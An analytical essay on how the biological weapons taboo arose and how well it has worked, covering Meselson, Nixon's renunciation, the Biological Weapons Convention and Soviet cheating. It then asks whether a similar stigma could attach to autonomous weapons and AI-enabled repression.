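# The biological weapons taboo as a model for stigmatizing dangerous AI

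## How did biological weapons come to be taboo?

Biological weapons are germs, or poisons made by living things, released on purpose to cause disease. A treaty bans them, and most people think it shameful even to own them. Some people want certain kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) to carry the same stigma. In the Future of Life Institute's *From DNA to Banning Biological Weapons With Matthew Meselson and Max Tegmark* (2019), the physicist Max Tegmark hoped for a similar stigma on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack. He was talking to Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who did much to end the American germ weapons programme.

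### Norm, taboo and stigma

A norm is a shared standard of what actors ought to do, whether or not it is law. A taboo is a norm so strong that people find breaking it abhorrent, not merely costly or illegal. Stigma is the disgrace attached to the people, firms or states that do what is forbidden.

Suppose an adviser proposes that a government grow anthrax for bombs. If the others object that their country has promised not to, but then weigh the consequences of getting caught, there is a norm against it. If the idea appals them and they never consider the consequences, it is taboo. If word gets out and no university will hire the adviser, that is stigma. Tegmark was describing stigma when he said that anyone at his university, MIT, who secretly started making germ weapons would struggle to recruit a single biology graduate student.

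Michelle Bentley, a professor of international relations, writes in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024), a collection edited by Nathan Paxton, that a taboo has three parts: disgust, stigmatization and "fetishization". By the last, she means that people treat the thing as an exceptional concern, set apart from other weapons. Stigma is therefore one part of a taboo, but it can also exist without disgust, as when a company is disgraced for tax fraud.

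### From the Geneva Protocol to Fort Detrick

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war, but states could still develop, make and store germ weapons. Meselson describes the protocol as a ban on first use, which left room for retaliation in kind. Japan used germ weapons in the Second World War, and the United States, which had not joined the protocol, built up its own programme at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

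Meselson came across that programme by accident. In the summer of 1963 the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired him as a consultant on nuclear weapons in Europe, which he knew nothing about, and he asked to look at chemical and biological weapons instead. On a tour of Fort Detrick he noticed a seven-storey building with false windows. His guide told him it held a fermentor for anthrax. Meselson asked why the country wanted anthrax, and the guide answered that biological weapons were much cheaper than nuclear ones.

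### The cheap-weapon argument

Back at his desk, Meselson concluded that the guide had given the best reason for stopping. Nuclear weapons cost so much, he argued, that few governments could build them, and the United States, which already had them, benefited from the high price. A cheap weapon that killed on the same scale would add little to what such a country could do, but a great deal to what a poor country or a terrorist group could do. A nuclear power therefore harmed itself by pioneering the cheap weapon, and it was badly placed to demand that others stop while still making the weapon itself. Meselson thought it should give up the weapon and seek a treaty. He granted that some states might cheat, but argued that a treaty would keep many others from starting and give grounds for acting against the cheats. In a later interview, Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, he illustrated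 the danger of cheap weapons by asking what would happen if hydrogen bombs cost a dollar apiece.

The argument appeals to the self-interest of a rich, nuclear-armed state, not to disgust. Meselson liked it because he thought it would persuade any reasonable official.

One weakness in Meselson's argument is the premise that germ weapons are cheap. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes and also writes in Paxton's collection, argues that they have mostly been slow, expensive and disappointing, because living agents are fragile and people learn to handle them only through years of laboratory practice. By her figures, the American programme took 27 years and about $700 million to produce a small arsenal of bombs. If she is right, Fort Detrick oversold its weapons and Meselson believed its claims. His conclusion still holds, since a costly and unreliable weapon is not worth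 having either, but saying that these weapons are cheap can do harm. She quotes a 1999 memo in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, then deputy head of al-Qaeda, wrote that the group had noticed these weapons because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Meselson himself told Statecraft that the safest course is to keep quiet about the subject.

The argument's other weakness is that it applies only to rich countries. By the same reasoning, a government that cannot afford a nuclear bomb has a strong motive to want biological weapons as a cheap substitute. Something else has to hold that government back, whether fear of the consequences, a treaty or revulsion.

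Meselson also had two moral motives. He hated to see people pervert biology, his own science, and he feared a war that never ended. In his view, spears, bullets and even nuclear bombs are extensions of a blow with the fist, and everyone knows when the fighting starts and stops. He saw autonomous weapons the same way. But an enemy could spread disease among people or crops in secret, year after year, and there would be no armistice because nobody had declared a war.

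### Why no armed service wanted germs

The campaign had a rare advantage because, by Meselson's account, none of the armed services was keen on biological weapons. The Army's Materiel Command developed them at Fort Detrick, but one of the services then had to agree to buy them. The Air Force could not calculate how many aircraft a mission needed, because nobody knew what dose would reach people on the ground or how many it would infect. The dose was known for tularemia, or rabbit fever, because Seventh-day Adventist volunteers, who objected to killing but were willing to serve, had let Army doctors infect them. Even so, the Air Force did not buy it, so far as Meselson knew. The Army worried about its own troops catching the disease, its officers thought the method dishonourable, and the Navy wanted to keep its ships clean. Support came mainly from the developers and their friends in Congress,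 and Meselson noticed that officers in the chemical and biological branch seldom rose above colonel.

The same man calls the weapon a menace in other hands and useless in American ones. These claims are consistent if the users want different things, since an air force needs predictable results to plan a campaign, while somebody can terrify a city without them.

### Nixon's two renunciations

Only the president could stop the programme, so Meselson set out to change the advice the president would hear. He lobbied senior officials, studied the field until he could out-argue the weapons developers in public, and gave the story to science journalists around the country. According to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012), over 5,000 scientists signed his petition. When Richard Nixon took office in 1969, his national security adviser was Henry Kissinger, Meselson's friend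 and neighbour at Harvard. The two men ran into each other at an airport, and Meselson offered to write Kissinger some papers.

Meselson told these stories half a century later and gave himself a central role, so they need checking. The declassified documents that Robert Wampler collected in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001) confirm that he mattered, but also show how many others were pressing for the same change. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked Kissinger for a review on 30 April 1969 because he expected growing criticism, and the review began on 28 May. Over the summer, the president's science advisers recommended that the country renounce offensive biological weapons and destroy its stocks. Meselson's paper on the Geneva Protocol dates from that September, according to the Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision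 1969*. By mid-November, Laird favoured keeping only research for defence and to guard against technological surprise. Wampler also stresses public anger over the Vietnam War and Nixon's wish for credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could not have achieved it.

Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969. The first item of his order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the Office of the Historian, required officials to refer to two separate programmes instead of "chemical and biological warfare". This put biological weapons in a separate category, which the United States could give up while keeping its chemical weapons. Meselson agreed that it still needed chemical weapons. An army that fears gas has to fight in masks and protective suits, which slow it down, and the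 Americans did not want to be the only side slowed down while the Soviets had a chemical stockpile.

Toxins fell between the two classes, because living things make them but chemists can too. Meselson recalls that when a reporter raised the question at the press briefing, Kissinger asked what toxins were. The stockpile included 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep toxins as an option, the State Department wanted to renounce them entirely, and a middle position would have allowed those synthesized by chemists. In January 1970 Meselson wrote a paper arguing for total renunciation. Borrowing a line from a *Washington Post* editorial, he asked how the president could renounce typhoid only to embrace botulism. Kissinger later told a mutual friend that this appeal to the president's credibility had settled the matter. That account is third-hand, and the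 line also varies between tellings, with nerve gas replacing typhoid in the Statecraft interview. The earlier version makes more sense, since Nixon had not given up nerve gas. Nixon added toxins to the ban in February 1970.

US biological weapons existed and worked better than Meselson suggests. He told Statecraft that he doubted whether the military had ever formally adopted any, but the stocks awaiting destruction included more than 200 pounds of anthrax. The arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, wrote that Nixon ended the programme just when it had "finally reached fruition after 25 years of effort". It may still be true that no general would fight to keep the weapons. The destruction was also incomplete. Senate hearings in 1975 revealed that the CIA had kept a small stock of agents against the president's orders.

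### What the treaty forbids

Britain had meanwhile drafted a treaty to ban the production and possession of germ weapons, and Nixon backed it. It became the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties promise never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" biological agents or toxins that have no peaceful purpose, or equipment for spreading them as weapons (quoted in AMPEID's *Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)*). They must destroy any they already have. The BWC does not itself ban use, but it reaffirms the Geneva Protocol, which does (Arms Control Association, *The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) At A Glance*). It permits research on defence.

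The treaty relies on what lawyers call the general purpose criterion, which makes an agent lawful or unlawful according to why someone holds it, rather than on a list of forbidden germs. For example, two laboratories might have the same strain of anthrax. One lawfully grows small amounts to test whether a vaccine protects animals, while the other violates the treaty by growing any amount to fill bombs. The cultures look identical under a microscope, so an investigator would have to judge from other evidence, such as whether the quantity makes sense for vaccine work, or why the second laboratory owns machines for drying spores into a fine powder. The rule covers germs nobody has yet discovered or engineered, but it makes a violation depend partly on somebody's intentions.

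No inspectorate exists to look for such evidence. A party that suspects another of cheating can consult that party or ask the UN Security Council to investigate (United Nations conference document, 2025). The Council has never ordered such an investigation, and any of its five permanent members could veto one. The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). Talks on an inspection protocol collapsed in 2001. A working group on strengthening the treaty meets again on 7–11 December 2026 (CBW Events, 2026) and will report to a review conference in 2027.

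Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is better than none, for a reason he learned from a Soviet negotiator. Governments usually decide in committee whether to break a treaty secretly. The soldiers may be in favour, but somebody from the foreign ministry will ask what happens to the country's other negotiations if the truth comes out. In the terms used above, that official is applying a norm, because a taboo would have kept the committee from discussing the idea at all.

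Membership is close to universal. The United Nations' *Report on universalization activities* counted 187 parties in 2024. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, which makes 189, the figure that the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) also gives. (SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* has 190.)

### Where the revulsion comes from

One account traces the revulsion to an ancient fear of poison and contagion. Hindu laws of war forbade poison, and some South American peoples allowed poisoned arrows in hunting but not in battle. Bentley (2023), in *The Biological Weapons Taboo*, describes disease as a peculiar weapon because it is invisible, it enters the body, and the victim cannot run from it as from a gunman or a burning building. This explains why so few people need persuading that germ warfare is vile, but not why the taboo arose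 when it did. The aversion is also not universal, since the Bible and the Quran both set rules for war without forbidding poison, and some European writers defended its use into the eighteenth century.

Another account traces the taboo to military honour, on the view that poison is for people who will not fight openly and lets the weak kill the strong. The Lieber Code, which the Union army adopted in 1863, banned poison entirely and placed anyone who used it outside the laws of war. A century later, Meselson found American officers who thought germ weapons dishonourable. Honour is hard to separate from convenience here, because the same officers also found these weapons unpredictable and dangerous to their own men. Honour also did not stop their colleagues from planning to destroy cities with nuclear weapons.

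A third view is that campaigners and lawyers built the norm. This explains why the ban covers possession as well as use, why it includes toxins, and why chemical weapons were left to another treaty. James Leonard, who negotiated for the United States, said the aim was to "get a norm on the books", and the BWC describes germ warfare as "repugnant to the conscience of mankind". Bentley takes this phrase as proof that the negotiators were writing down a taboo that already existed, but they could just as easily have been trying to create one. Some scholars instead read the treaty as self-interested, and a government that had given up a weapon and wanted to deny it to everyone else would also use this language.

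Disgust at biological weapons was there from the beginning, but it did not stop the United States from running a weapons programme for 27 years. Chemical weapons offer a rough comparison. The Geneva Protocol condemned them in the same sentence as biological weapons, and the horror of poison is at least as old as the horror of plague, but American commanders thought gas useful and kept it in 1969 while giving up biological weapons, which they did not much want. The toxin decision is the best evidence that disgust mattered, because the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep their options and the embarrassment of embracing botulism seems to have decided the outcome. But they had little to give up, since they thought only one of the toxins, an incapacitating one, worth further research.

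Military indifference, helped by an old disgust, probably made the ban easy. The ban then plausibly deepened the disgust, though this is harder to document. Tegmark's remark about graduate students is only an impression. Still, the treaty ended lawful careers in germ weapons, and a biologist who trains today is unlikely to meet a respected colleague who makes them.

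## Has the taboo kept states from biological weapons?

Hardly anyone has used biological weapons in war since 1945. A taboo could explain this, but so could the weapons working badly. The governments that built them despite the taboo provide better evidence, since their conduct shows what the taboo failed to prevent and how it changed the behaviour of those who broke it.

### A century of programmes

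Governments hide their germ weapons, so every count is an estimate. Paxton's collection gives the results of the fullest unclassified survey, by the weapons historian Seth Carus. Of the 44 countries suspected since 1915, 23 had a programme or probably did, three only considered one, and 18 probably never had one. Carus and Glenn Cross later estimated that the number of active programmes peaked at ten in the late 1970s, just after the BWC came into force (*Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon?*, 2025). Most programmes were tiny, with fewer than 100 staff and no effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have learned how to spread germs on a large scale.

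Actual use is rarer still. According to *A Short History of Biological Warfare* (Carus, 2017), German agents carried out the first organised campaign, a series of sabotage operations in the First World War. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War were by far the most extensive and killed almost all the known victims of biological warfare, most of them Chinese civilians. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021) also reports some clandestine use against Germany in that war, and very little use since.

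Most programmes after 1945 belonged to intelligence and security services, which wanted to kill particular people quietly. Rhodesia and South Africa both used biological agents against guerrillas, and hardly anyone noticed at the time. South Africa's programme ran from 1981 to 1995, when the BWC was already in force. Rhodesia's political leaders were complicit in their country's programme but, as Cross and Carus note, tried hard to distance themselves from it.

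The taboo did not restrain Aum Shinrikyo, an apocalyptic Japanese cult that tried several times in the 1990s to carry out large biological attacks. Every attempt failed, and in 1995 the cult attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas instead. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats Aum as a group that never acquired the practical skill the work demands. The anthrax letters of 2001 did kill people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that a single scientist from the US biodefence programme had sent them. Skill explains the difference between the two cases, since neither the cult nor the sender had scruples about using biological weapons.

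### Cheating in secret

The Soviet Union was one of the BWC's three depositary governments, which keep the official copies of the treaty. It ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. According to Cross and Carus, it lasted more than six decades and employed tens of thousands of people. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the programme spent its last 20 years trying, without success, to engineer new pathogens. Its most ambitious work therefore took place largely while the Soviet Union was a party to the treaty.

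In 1979 anthrax leaked at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people. Wikipedia's *History of biological warfare* describes the leak as the first sign to the outside world that the Soviet programme was still running. American intelligence still grossly underestimated the programme afterwards, which a former head of the US National Intelligence Council called the country's worst intelligence failure of the Cold War. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

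The Soviet case shows that a government can endorse a norm in public and break it in secret for years, and the BWC gave nobody the right to inspect. The case also counts against Meselson's hope that somebody from the foreign ministry would talk a government out of cheating, since in Moscow either nobody objected or the objection failed.

Iraq did much the same on a smaller scale. *The Illogic of the Biological Weapons Taboo* (McCauley and Payne, 2010) recounts that Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 and then hid a weapons programme behind pharmaceutical research. Outsiders discovered the programme only when inspectors entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors were there because Iraq had lost the war, not because of the BWC.

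### The failed inspection protocol

In 1991 the parties to the BWC set up a group of experts to study verification, and from 1995 negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty. The United States rejected the final draft in July 2001 and called for an end to the negotiating group. American officials said the inspections would cost too much and still fail to catch violators. Donald Mahley, the US special negotiator, pointed out that the country had tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and that almost any serious biological laboratory could switch to weapons work. Officials also feared that inspections would endanger drug companies' trade secrets and the security of biodefence research.

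Their doubts about detection were reasonable. Tristan Volpe, another contributor to Paxton's collection, places biotechnology in a "dead zone" for arms control, because military work looks like civilian work and the same industry does both. Inspectors would have to be very intrusive and might still find nothing. Even supporters of inspection found the draft weak. A team of industry and inspection specialists convened by the Stimson Center thought it provided too few inspectors and too little time on site. These weaknesses were a reason to strengthen the draft, but the United States proposed tighter export controls and laws against bioterrorism in its place.

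Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the Americans misunderstood what inspections are for. A government hiding a weapons program has to stop or move the work when it expects inspectors, and moving living agents can destroy them. Staff may also lose knowledge during the interruption. On this view, even mediocre inspections would do some good, whether or not they ever caught a violator.

A quarter of a century later, the parties are still discussing the matter. In August 2026 their working group made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained divided over transfers of biological materials and equipment, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Some states want easier access for peaceful purposes, while others want to keep their right to refuse transfers. The delegates had five negotiating days left to agree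 on recommendations in seven areas, including verification.

When those five days began on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the opening meeting that the treaty also lacks a permanent body to assess new science (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)). The delegates are discussing only "a path towards" stronger verification (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* (2026)), so even full agreement would not produce inspectors soon. The United States has proposed using AI to monitor compliance. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, calls the idea promising but warns that violators could adapt the same algorithms to evade detection.

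### Is the taboo dangerous?

Phillip McCauley, a former laboratory researcher, and Rodger Payne, a political scientist, argue that a taboo without inspections can make war more likely. They start from Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's 1961 theory that arms control exists to reduce the risk of war. On this theory, governments can never be sure of each other's intentions, so they should limit capabilities, above all the weapons that tempt a rival to strike first.

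McCauley and Payne think the taboo on using biological weapons has grown stronger, as governments gave up the right they had reserved under the Geneva Protocol to retaliate in kind. But efforts to establish inspections failed, so states kept laboratories that could make the weapons. The nuclear taboo also leaves weapons in place, but it is reinforced by deterrence. Deterrence is less reliable against biological weapons because the victim may never learn who attacked. Governments therefore fear a weapon they can neither see nor reliably deter, and the more abhorrent they find it, McCauley and Payne argue, the more readily they will attack a country they merely suspect of having it. Their example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which President Bush later defended by citing "weapons of mass destruction–related program activities". They want to keep the taboo and add inspections, as the ban on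 chemical weapons does.

Bentley replies that such critics underrate the taboo. In her chapter for Paxton's collection, she separates "strategic restraint", which makes an attack impossible or unprofitable, from "normative restraint", which makes people unwilling to consider it. Strategic restraint leaves the motive intact, so the danger returns when circumstances change. She argues that if the taboo were strong enough, nobody would want the weapons and no other controls would be necessary, though she offers this as a thought experiment and accepts that in practice they are. Her proposals include educating officials about the taboo and writing it into more agreements, on the model of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which was designed to stigmatize them. She also points out that the Soviet revelations did not lead the United States to restart its own programme. She thinks they strengthened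 the taboo by bringing more condemnation of germ warfare.

McCauley and Payne disagree with Bentley partly because they define "taboo" differently. They mean a taboo on use, while Bentley means revulsion at both use and possession. The record supports McCauley and Payne on the need for inspections. The Soviet Union cheated for most of two decades under a treaty that already described the weapons as repugnant, and Bentley's thought experiment leaves out governments that do not share this revulsion.

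Their claim about war has less support. The fears about Iraq also covered nuclear and chemical weapons, so it is hard to say how much the taboo on biological weapons contributed. They also thought further proliferation seemed inevitable without broader arms control, and cited an estimate of 14 active programmes. The US government's April 2025 report, which Cross and Carus summarise, lists offensive programmes only in Russia and North Korea, along with suspicions about Iran and China. Some of the 14 may never have existed, but the predicted spread has not appeared. Bentley is right that exposure of the Soviet programme set off no rush to copy it, but a government that thought the weapons useless would also have had no reason to do so.

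### Other reasons for restraint

Bentley argues that the taboo must be the reason nobody uses biological weapons. Analysts disagree about how useful the weapons are, she says, so uselessness cannot be the reason. This does not follow, because a general who is unsure whether a weapon works already has a reason not to use it, and there are several other possible explanations besides the taboo.

States may also have avoided biological weapons because their effects are unpredictable. Sunlight weakens biological agents, and wind and terrain can limit how far they spread. Kissinger thought this made them of little use for retaliation or deterrence, and it also made it hard for the US Air Force to plan missions with them. These problems matter much less in an assassination with ricin, which may be why small covert uses continued after large attacks had stopped.

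Attackers may also hold back for fear of infecting their own side. This is a strong reason not to release smallpox, and COVID-19 showed every government how far a contagious disease can travel. But this fear does not explain restraint with anthrax, which the American, Soviet and Iraqi programmes all produced, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person.

The difficulty of making biological weapons explains many of the failures. When the Soviet laboratory Vector took over production of a smallpox weapon, its staff included experienced virologists, but according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they still needed five years and on-site training from the weapon's original designers to get good results. A small state or a cult would struggle to match that expertise and training. But the two superpowers did get working weapons, and neither is known to have used them in a large attack, so difficulty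 cannot be the only explanation.

Nuclear weapons probably account for some of the rest. Britain, France and the United States gave up biological weapons and relied on nuclear deterrence. Paxton cites a study by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang which found that countries with nuclear weapons were much less likely to start a biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union is the major exception, since it kept making biological weapons despite its enormous nuclear arsenal. This explanation also doesn't cover the many countries that have neither kind of weapon.

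No single explanation fits every case, but together the explanations other than the taboo account for most of the record. Cross and Carus conclude that the weapons' limited usefulness "almost certainly outweighs" the taboo. In their view, this limited usefulness also supports the norm, because governments willingly agree to give up weapons they do not want and gain some diplomatic credit for doing so.

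### Will better biology start an arms race?

Cross and Carus wrote their article to answer a newer worry, that advances in the life sciences will make germ weapons attractive and set off a race to build them. They consider this highly unlikely. In past arms races, such as the one between Britain and Germany over battleships, each side could see and count what the other was building. Biological programmes are secret and rarely keep stockpiles, relying on plants that can produce and fill weapons when needed, so a government cannot know whether it is ahead or behind. Cross and Carus also cite Russia's decade of accusations that the United States and others run germ weapons programmes, which serves as a rough natural experiment. If suspicion were enough to start a race, some state should have responded by building weapons, but they find no evidence that any did.

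Their case has two weak points. They say that the number of suspected programmes is historically low, but also that intelligence agencies are largely unable to detect small covert ones, so the true number could be higher. They also argue that norms cannot be the main restraint, because challenges to them have grown without any rise in programmes. Yet they conclude that the norms "so far remain intact", and if so, the lack of a rise does not show what would happen without them.

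New technology could also change how much the taboo matters relative to technical difficulty. In 2025 Cross and Carus judged the effect of AI on the threat "untested and unproven". Guterres warned in December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News, that AI and biotechnology were making the destructive power of biology more accessible. If he is right, difficulty will hold back fewer people, and restraint will depend more on whether they find the weapons abhorrent.

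### What the taboo has done

The best evidence for the taboo is that governments which break it hide what they are doing. Only the United States and Egypt have publicly acknowledged a biological weapons capability while they had one. No government seeks prestige by announcing that it has anthrax weapons, although states test nuclear bombs partly to impress others. Some of this secrecy is ordinary military practice that predates the BWC. Still, Cross and Carus, who are sceptical of the taboo, accept that governments hide these programmes because they fear the political consequences, and that the motive for secrecy grew after the treaty.

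Secrecy makes the weapons less useful. A state cannot deter an enemy with a weapon it denies having. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley adds that covert programmes keep their staff in separate compartments, so people cannot share what they learn and problems go unsolved. By driving programmes into secrecy, the taboo causes some of the uselessness that sceptics offer as an alternative explanation for states' restraint. It probably does not cause most of it, because American scientists needed about 20 years to master their agents even when the work was legal.

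The taboo gave governments another reason not to seek biological weapons, which few of them wanted much in the first place. It may well have persuaded some undecided governments, although such decisions seldom leave a public record. It did not stop the Soviet Union, Iraq or South Africa from developing them. It has also never been tested against a biological weapon that was reliable and easy to make, because no government is known to have had one.

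## Could some uses of AI be stigmatized in the same way?

Few governments ever strongly wanted biological weapons, so the taboo against them has been easy to maintain. A taboo against autonomous weapons would be harder to maintain, because drones are cheap, they have proved useful in Ukraine, and armies want more of them. Autonomous weapons are also the use of AI that campaigners have most directly compared to biological weapons.

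### The researchers' letter

The Future of Life Institute (2015), which Tegmark leads, released an open letter against autonomous weapons at an international AI conference on 28 July. By one early count, it had 20,171 signatures, including 2,981 from AI and robotics researchers. In the text, which appears in The Conversation's *We must stop killer robots before they are built*, the signatories wrote that most chemists and biologists "have no interest" in building chemical or biological weapons, and that most AI researchers feel the same about AI weapons and fear that anyone who builds them will disgrace the field. The signatories also feared that the weapons would reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing.

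The Future of Life Institute cited precedents from physics as well as biology, noting that physicists had supported the bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. It asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would not cover defensive systems or any weapon that a person properly supervises.

The letter is good evidence that many researchers disliked the idea, and Meselson's petition against germ weapons had drawn a similar response. But signing a letter takes little effort, and biologists were less opposed to weapons work than this comparison suggests, since both superpowers found plenty of them to work on germ weapons. Biologists' distaste for such work probably owes much to the ban. If so, AI researchers cannot count on their own distaste to produce one.

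### Tegmark's case and Meselson's doubts

Tegmark took the comparison further in his 2019 conversation with Meselson, which the Future of Life Institute published. He had the impression that biology students would refuse to help make germ weapons, and he argued that their refusal holds back a weapons programme even where inspectors cannot find everything. He said that if people could attach a similar shame to autonomous weapons, it would restrain those who wanted to build them, even without perfect inspection. Meselson answered that this made "perfect sense".

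Meselson agreed only with Tegmark's claim that a stigma would be powerful if somebody could create it. He had already doubted that anybody could. He said treaties on "war between robots" might be much harder to get, though he added that he had not thought the matter through.

His doubt began with the way the weapons kill. Germs kill differently from the long line of weapons that extend a blow of the fist. An autonomous weapon that fires bullets belongs to that line, one step on from the drone, so there is no obvious point at which people would start to feel disgust. Tegmark conceded that this made it harder to decide where a ban should start.

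The response to other weapons suggests that the difficulty is smaller than Meselson thought. By his account, a nuclear bomb is also a kind of blow, yet there is a strong taboo on using one. Landmines kill with blast and metal, as shells do, and most countries have joined the 1997 treaty against them. People hate landmines largely because these weapons kill soldiers and children alike and nobody chooses the victims. People can evidently be disgusted by the lack of a human decision as well as by the injury, and autonomous weapons could provoke the same reaction.

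Meselson's other reason for doubt is harder to answer. Hardly anyone in the military had wanted biological weapons, but he knew that the American military and its research agency, DARPA, were "very interested" in autonomous weapons. Tegmark had just observed that enthusiasts praise autonomous weapons for being cheap. Meselson had earlier argued that a rich country should give up a weapon if it would be cheap, but that argument worked best when the rich country was the pioneer and could keep the price high by stopping, and cheap drones are already on sale to everybody.

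### Inspection and the software update

Tegmark also asked about inspection, pointing out that critics who say nobody could verify a ban on autonomous weapons could have said the same of the BWC. Meselson thought such critics misunderstood verification. In his view, inspectors and spies can miss some hidden weapons as long as they keep looking with a fair chance of finding one, and the penalty for that one is heavy. He credited the idea to people who worked on nuclear treaties, among them Douglas MacEachin of the CIA.

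If a government hides 50 forbidden missiles, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of being discovered, the chance that all of them stay hidden is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. The government therefore runs a 92 per cent risk of exposure. If it hides only five, the risk falls to about 23 per cent, and the penalty has to be correspondingly worse to deter it. The BWC provided neither regular searches nor a guaranteed penalty, and the Soviet Union violated the treaty for years.

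Meselson's method relies on inspectors recognising a forbidden object when they find it. But a drone might spot vehicles with its camera, mark each one on a screen, and wait for an operator to press a key before it attacks. If the manufacturer then sends out a software update that removes the wait, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, though its frame, camera, explosive and nearly all of its code are unchanged. An inspector who examined it before the update would have found nothing wrong.

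Anthrax poses a similar problem under the BWC, and investigators have to judge it by its context. With drones, they could compare the number of operators with the number of aircraft, since fifty people cannot approve every attack by 10,000 drones flying at once. They could also check whether a drone keeps choosing new targets after an enemy jams its radio link, which would show that nobody is pressing the key. Captured drones and engineers willing to talk would provide further evidence. However, most of this evidence appears only once a war has started. Until then, a government could keep the key press and hold in reserve the update that would remove it.

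The update weakens Tegmark's argument more than Meselson's. A biology student asked to work on an anthrax bomb knows what to refuse. But hundreds of engineers can do respectable work on a supervised drone, and one of them may then remove the supervision. Stigma could prevent this only if people also found the supervised weapon shameful, which few governments do, or if it restrained a commander who was already losing a war.

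### Where governments stand

In a joint appeal on 25 August 2026, the leaders of the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" by letting machines target people without a human decision. They called for a mixture of bans and restrictions rather than a blanket ban. They also argued, much as the 2015 letter had, that governments could not stay passive when the engineers themselves were asking for limits. *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that neither organisation had confirmed any use of such weapons in battle. According to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), fighting forces have deployed drones that can strike targets independently, but only a few times.

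The appeal was aimed at a conference in Geneva that November, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met to decide what to do about AI weapons. The convention's 128 parties act by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening negotiations on rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is detailed. A clear majority backed talks on a binding protocol, with a 2028 deadline. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still committed governments to "negotiate" an instrument containing "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of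 "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions.

Experts now have until 2028 to draft the rules, and governments have not decided whether these will be legally binding. Løvold blames the United States as well as Russia for weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement". Tegmark complained that governments had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year".

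Nine days later the Pentagon set out its timetable for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command will bring the military's scattered drone projects under one four-star headquarters and should begin operating by 1 October 2027. Officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January, and they have told the armed services to create careers in robotics.

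Meselson judged how much an army values a weapon by the rank of the officers in charge, and only colonels had been in charge of germ weapons. A four-star general or admiral will run the new command and will presumably fight for its budget. The command's mission covers unmanned weapons in general, many of which have a human operator, so it does not prove that the United States will let drones choose whom to kill. But a ban would face organised opposition of a kind that Meselson never met.

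Governments hide their germ weapons programmes, but Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, announced the drone command in a speech. He named the project behind it after the Battle of Agincourt, where English longbowmen beat a larger French army in armour. He wanted listeners to think of cheap drones defeating expensive weapons, and he clearly expected them to be impressed.

Governments that want a treaty could still write one elsewhere, as Løvold urges and as the opponents of landmines did. It would bind only the countries that joined, though it might eventually embarrass the rest. But some of the armies that want these weapons have widespread sympathy. Keaten reports that Ukraine is trying to deploy more armed ground robots to relieve its outnumbered infantry, and it would be hard to persuade Ukraine's supporters that this is shameful.

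### AI as a tool of repression

Repression looks easier to condemn. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, calls for an "international taboo" on the worst abuses of powerful AI. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, maker of the AI model Claude, argues that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse to be cruel. A dictator with powerful AI could do without these people.

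If he is right, Tegmark's argument is weaker too, because a stigma works by making people refuse to take part. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of the code at Anthropic. A weapons programme that could rely on AI in the same way would need fewer willing engineers.

Amodei would forbid even democracies to use AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, which he calls "entirely illegitimate". He imagines a government recording all public conversations, which he thinks the US constitution would probably allow. AI could then transcribe them and identify disloyal citizens. He would let democracies keep fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, under safeguards, because they may need both against autocracies. His main fear about the weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey.

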